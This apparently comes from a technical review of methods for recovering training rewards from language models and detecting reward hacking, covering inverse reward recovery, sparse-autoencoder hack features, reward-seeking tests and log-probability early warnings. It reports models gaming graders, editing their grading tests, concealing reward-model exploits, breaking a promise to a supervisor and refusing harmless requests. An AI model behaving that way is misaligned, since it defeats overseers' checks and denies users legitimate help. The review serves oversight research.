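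### Recovering a toxicity reward

Three proposed methods fit a reward to text sampled from a model before and after training. They suit an auditor who can collect responses but can't see the logits.

In an early attempt, *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) trained two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. To recover that reward, it trained a linear layer on top of the base model's hidden representations to score non-toxic text higher than toxic text. If $x$ is the non-toxic text's score minus the toxic text's score, the loss is $-x$ when $x$ is positive and $-2x$ when $x$ is negative, which gives wrongly ranked pairs twice the weight. On 500 held-out sentences, the recovered rewards were right 84% of the time for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

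These figures are weak evidence about the training reward, because the researchers chose the pairs by their toxicity labels. They used non-toxic text to represent the trained model and toxic text to represent the base model, so the method would have produced a toxicity detector almost regardless of what the training rewarded.

Two of the results support this reading. First, the recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the classifier used as the training reward. A faithful copy would have reproduced the classifier's mistakes, which are what an audit is meant to find. Second, the recovery worked better on the larger model, although training had hardly changed that model. On prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, its rate of toxic text fell only from 23.7% to 22.2%, while the smaller model's fell from 12.4% to 6.7%.

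Joselowitz and colleagues also saved a recovered reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these rewards performed about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. A single classifier supplied the training reward, so this variety must come from the method, although the researchers welcome it as a reflection of the range of human preferences. Part of the variety is harmless, since adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the loss.

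When the researchers started from poorly trained models, the recovered reward for the smaller one was right only 50% of the time. They suggest that such a result can reveal flawed training, but it could equally mean that the recovery failed, and an auditor can't tell which from the score alone.

### Inferring a range of rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) dropped the labels in *The Alignment Auditor*. For each prompt, they pair a continuation from the trained model with one from the baseline model, regardless of what either says. Because many rewards can explain the same behaviour, they infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best guess. The audit has three stages.

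The first stage infers the distribution. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ comes from a language model's own representation of the text and $\theta$ contains the weights. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, with the trained model's text as the preferred text in each pair. Bayesian inference starts from a prior centered on zero and produces a mean and a spread for each weight.

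In the second stage, the researchers check how far to trust the result. They split the data into five rounds and use the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next. The spread should shrink as evidence accumulates. They also measure how much the plausible rewards differ on a particular text, and treat a large difference as a warning.

In the third stage, the baseline model is trained on the average recovered reward and then compared with a model trained on the true reward.

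The main tests used Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The true reward was a toxicity classifier for detoxification and a public reward model for helpfulness. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good text scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Task and model | Picks the trained model's text | AUROC for single texts |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxification, 1B | 75.2% | 0.83 |
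| Detoxification, 8B | 77.3% | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness, 1B | 72.5% | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness, 8B | 72.9% | 0.70 |

An accuracy of 75% may be better than it looks, because a trained model often writes the same things as its baseline, and no method can tell identical responses apart. In the two-token example, even the exact log ratios would pick out the trained model's response only 67% of the time, counting ties as half right. Someone with the logits could calculate this maximum for a real model and compare the recovered reward's accuracy with it.

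The paper's evidence that its probabilities are reliable is less convincing. For the smaller detoxification model, it reports a Brier score of 0.053 on pairs. This score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. The squared gap is at least 0.25 whenever the wrong text gets the higher probability. That happens in 24.8% of pairs, so the score should be at least 0.062, and the two reported figures can't come from the same predictions.

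A narrow distribution can still be wrong. If the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features, more data will narrow the distribution around the best approximation, even if that approximation is poor. After five rounds, the distribution was far narrower than after a single-round fit, but accuracy on pairs was about the same (75.2%, compared with 76.0% for the single-round fit).

The disagreement measure helped detect unusual text. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, it distinguished the affected outputs from the others with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, while the toxicity classifier did little better than guessing. Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between this measure and a text's distance from the training data. That is less impressive, because with a linear reward both quantities are weighted sums of squared features, so a strong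 correlation is almost guaranteed. The measure could also miss a hack that the trained model uses all the time, because the hack would appear throughout the data and the plausible rewards might all score it highly.

In the third stage, a model trained on the reward recovered in the first round learned to write fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words and make no sense. The model under audit wrote coherent text, so the fault came from the recovered reward and not from the original one. Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. The researchers report this test only for detoxification.

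Passing the third stage is good evidence that the reward was recovered correctly. It can't show whether the original reward was sound, because an accurate copy of a reward that scores padded text higher will also train a model to pad.

### Picking out the trained model's response

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) fit a neural network instead of a weighted sum. For each prompt, they sample one response from the trained model and four from the baseline, and train the network to give the trained model's response the highest score. A softmax turns the five scores into probabilities.

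We can work out what the network would learn with unlimited data. Suppose there are $K$ responses from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and that response $i$ came from the trained model $\pi$. The probability of drawing the whole set is then

$$\pi(y_i \mid x)\prod_{j \neq i}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}\prod_{j}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x)$$

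The last product is the same whichever response came from the trained model, so it cancels when we apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(i \mid x, y_0,\dots,y_K) = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_j \pi(y_j \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x)}$$

This is the softmax of the log ratios. The ideal score is therefore

$$R(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

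where $c(x)$ can be any number that depends only on the prompt. In the two-token example, an ideal network shown AA and AB would be 88% sure that AA came from the trained model. With a single baseline response, the calculation gives the Bradley–Terry comparison that Bou and colleagues use, so their method estimates the log ratio too, as closely as a weighted sum of features can.

Someone with both models' logits could get this number directly by adding up the log ratios of the tokens, with no training and no estimation error. The calculation also holds for any two models, although Beigi and colleagues derive it by assuming that the trained model is soft-optimal. Training a network therefore doesn't avoid any of the conditions for reading a log ratio as a reward. (One of their equations leaves out $\beta$, so the network learns the reward divided by $\beta$. This doesn't change how it ranks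 responses.)

The network needs only samples, and researchers can break its score down into parts. It may also handle paraphrases better, as explicit reward models usually do, though the paper doesn't test this. However, the network can rely on one easy clue and miss other differences. If the trained model starts nearly every answer with "Certainly" and the baseline never does, the network can tell them apart by that word alone and may not learn that the trained model also pads its answers.

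Beigi and colleagues tested the method with five known reward models. They used each one to train Llama-2-7B, recovered a reward from the samples, and compared it with the original. In their results table, the Spearman correlation between the two rewards, a measure of how similarly they rank the same items, ranges from 0.81 to 0.89. Only one of the five reached 0.89, although the introduction says they all did. The recovered reward agreed with the original on 84% to 88% of pairs.

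They then trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred these to the original trained models in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. DPO with the trained model's responses as the preferred ones came slightly closer to 50%, at 49.6% against 48.1% for the network. The win rates are more reliable than the paper's KL divergences, some of which differ by a factor of ten between the text and the tables.

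These results are encouraging for log ratios generally. The trained models almost certainly weren't exactly soft-optimal, but the difference between each one and its baseline still ranked responses much as the training reward did. However, the conditions were favourable, because the researchers had the exact baseline model and only one stage of training, with a single reward, separated it from the trained model. The paper also doesn't compare the network's scores with the log ratios, so we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement with the training reward comes from the network and how much from the training.

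### Labelling parts of the reward as hacks

Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder to find out what a recovered reward favours. The autoencoder rewrites the network's last hidden layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The network's final step is linear, so the score is the sum of the active features' contributions. GPT-4o interprets a feature by reading the passages that activate it most and summarising what they have in common.

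The method then needs examples of hacking. For each feature, it calculates the average contribution to the score on hacked responses, $\bar H_i$, and compares this with the feature's mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on ordinary data:

$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The method flags a feature if $\bar H_i$ is positive and $H_i$ is greater than 2. Suppose a feature for clear explanations normally contributes 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and contributes 1.2 on hacked responses. Its $H_i$ is 0.4, so the method does not flag it. Now suppose a feature for repetition normally contributes 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and contributes 0.6 on hacked responses. Its $H_i$ is 2.5, so the method flags it.

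On a dataset with a bias towards long answers, the method flagged 22 features, including ones for restating points, adding caveats and padding with lists. On one that encouraged excessive caution, it flagged 19, mostly for refusals and hedging. The total contribution of the flagged features then served as a hacking score for new responses:

| Kind of hacking | Flagged features | Training reward | Simple rule |
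|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic over-optimisation | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Long answers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Excessive caution | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The figures are AUROCs, and the simple rule for long answers uses length. The flagged features did best in every case, but they used labelled hacks, which the other scores did not. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary classifier trained on the same examples.

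Retraining gives stronger evidence that the flagged features helped cause the model's excessive caution. When the researchers penalised those features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the model refused harmful requests about as often as before. To trace the caution to the original reward, an auditor would still have to add caveats or refusals to otherwise similar responses and check whether that reward scored them higher.

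Beigi and colleagues estimate that the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, and they acknowledge that someone must already know what the hacking looks like. An unforeseen hack would have no labelled examples, so even if its features were in the dictionary, nothing would mark them as suspicious.

Detectors trained on known hacks may not transfer to new ones. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, found that fine-tuning a language model to recognise hacking improved its average performance on kinds of data left out of training, but worsened it on one such dataset, School of Reward Hacks. Using reinforcement learning to train the model to reason before stating a probability slightly improved performance on that dataset.

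A good test of these methods would hide the fault from the auditors. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have released a suitable model, which exploits biases in reward models and conceals this. Auditors could try to recover its reward without labelled examples and compare the result with the objective the researchers planted.

### When behaviour depends on what the grader is thought to reward

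All of these methods assume that a model favours certain kinds of response. Some models instead favour whatever they expect to be rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their output. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a model that does what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

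To separate them, the researchers change a model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. The documents never show a model acting on the preferences they describe, so the copies can't simply imitate an example.

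The grader and another party need to have conflicting preferences for the test to separate them. In earlier experiments, the documents described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain coding style might then adopt that style to please users.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

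| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column is also a difference in log ratios. If we take the copy in the "honesty" column as the reference model, the implicit reward is $4.2\beta$ higher for breaking the promise than for keeping it. Both late copies went through the same reinforcement learning, with the same reward, and differ only in the documents they were given afterwards. An auditor who recovered a reward from one copy might report that the model values honesty, and from the other that it values finishing the task. Each report would correctly describe how that copy behaves, but neither would identify the reward used in training.

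So a reward recovered from a reward-seeking model holds only for the model's beliefs at the time. An auditor could try to vary those beliefs by mentioning different graders in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues avoided this because a capable model may recognise the prompt as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote code in the style that users preferred.

Reward-seeking can develop even when the reward is correct, because a model that accurately predicts what its grader will reward scores full marks. A faulty reward seems to strengthen it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks in which the model could edit the tests used to grade its work. Højmark and colleagues then gave copies of this model opposite beliefs about which coding style the grader preferred. The copies' use of that style differed by 86 percentage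 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

The researchers suggest that a sudden rise in this gap during training could be a sign to developers that the grader is rewarding something unintended. This would be evidence about the training reward that can't be obtained from log ratios alone, but the researchers have not yet tested this idea in a live run.

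When tested on models trained to please a known party, the method identified the right party in most cases, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four evaluations. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have had side effects. The early version of o3 broke its promise less often after fine-tuning on either set of documents, perhaps because both sets discuss honesty at length.

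### Looking for early signs in log-probabilities

If training is gradually teaching a model to hack, the log-probability of a hack should rise before anyone sees one. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tested this with GPT-OSS-20b on programming problems that had exploitable checkers. The researchers fine-tuned the model on some kinds of exploit, saved checkpoints at intervals, and tried to predict from the first few checkpoints which other kinds it would later use more than 10% of the time.

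The simplest predictor was the trend in the log-probability of example exploits, which amounts to a log ratio between later and earlier versions of the model. It did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.50. The researchers measured the probability of the exploit immediately after the problem, but the model normally reasons before it answers.

A method that included the reasoning did much better. The researchers trained a second copy of the model to produce exploits, collected the openings of its reasoning, and had the original model continue from them. The second copy chooses these openings far more often than the original would, so each resulting exploit needs a smaller weight. Importance sampling provides it:

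$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)}$$

Here $E_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise, and $p(z_i)$ and $q(z_i)$ are the probabilities of the opening $z_i$ under the original model and the second copy. If an opening is 1,000 times as likely under the second copy as under the original model, an exploit that follows it counts as 1/1,000 of an exploit.

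The trend in these estimates predicted later exploits with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00. EleutherAI warns that the task was too easy because it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. The models were also trained with supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

The estimates were far too low at first, by a factor of roughly 100,000 in the earliest version, where the true rate of exploits was about 3 in 10,000. Most early exploits seem to have been accidents. Of the 56 that the researchers examined from one early version, 62.5% followed reasoning that never mentioned cheating, so openings about cheating missed the usual route to an exploit. In a later version, the share was only 17%. An auditor who searches for deliberate hacking could therefore overlook the stage at which a faulty reward begins to reinforce exploits.

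A large change in log-probabilities also doesn't show whether the change is bad. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a small study of a Qwen model playing a word game, used records of an old policy to estimate how well new ones would perform. The estimates failed for every policy that had learned to hack, because these policies did things the old one had almost never done. A harmless change of strategy can also make the estimates fail, so the study needed a second signal to distinguish it from hacking.

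Other researchers examine more than the probabilities. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients, which describe how training on a response would change the model's parameters. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) studies what a model learns about a faulty reward before any hacking is visible.
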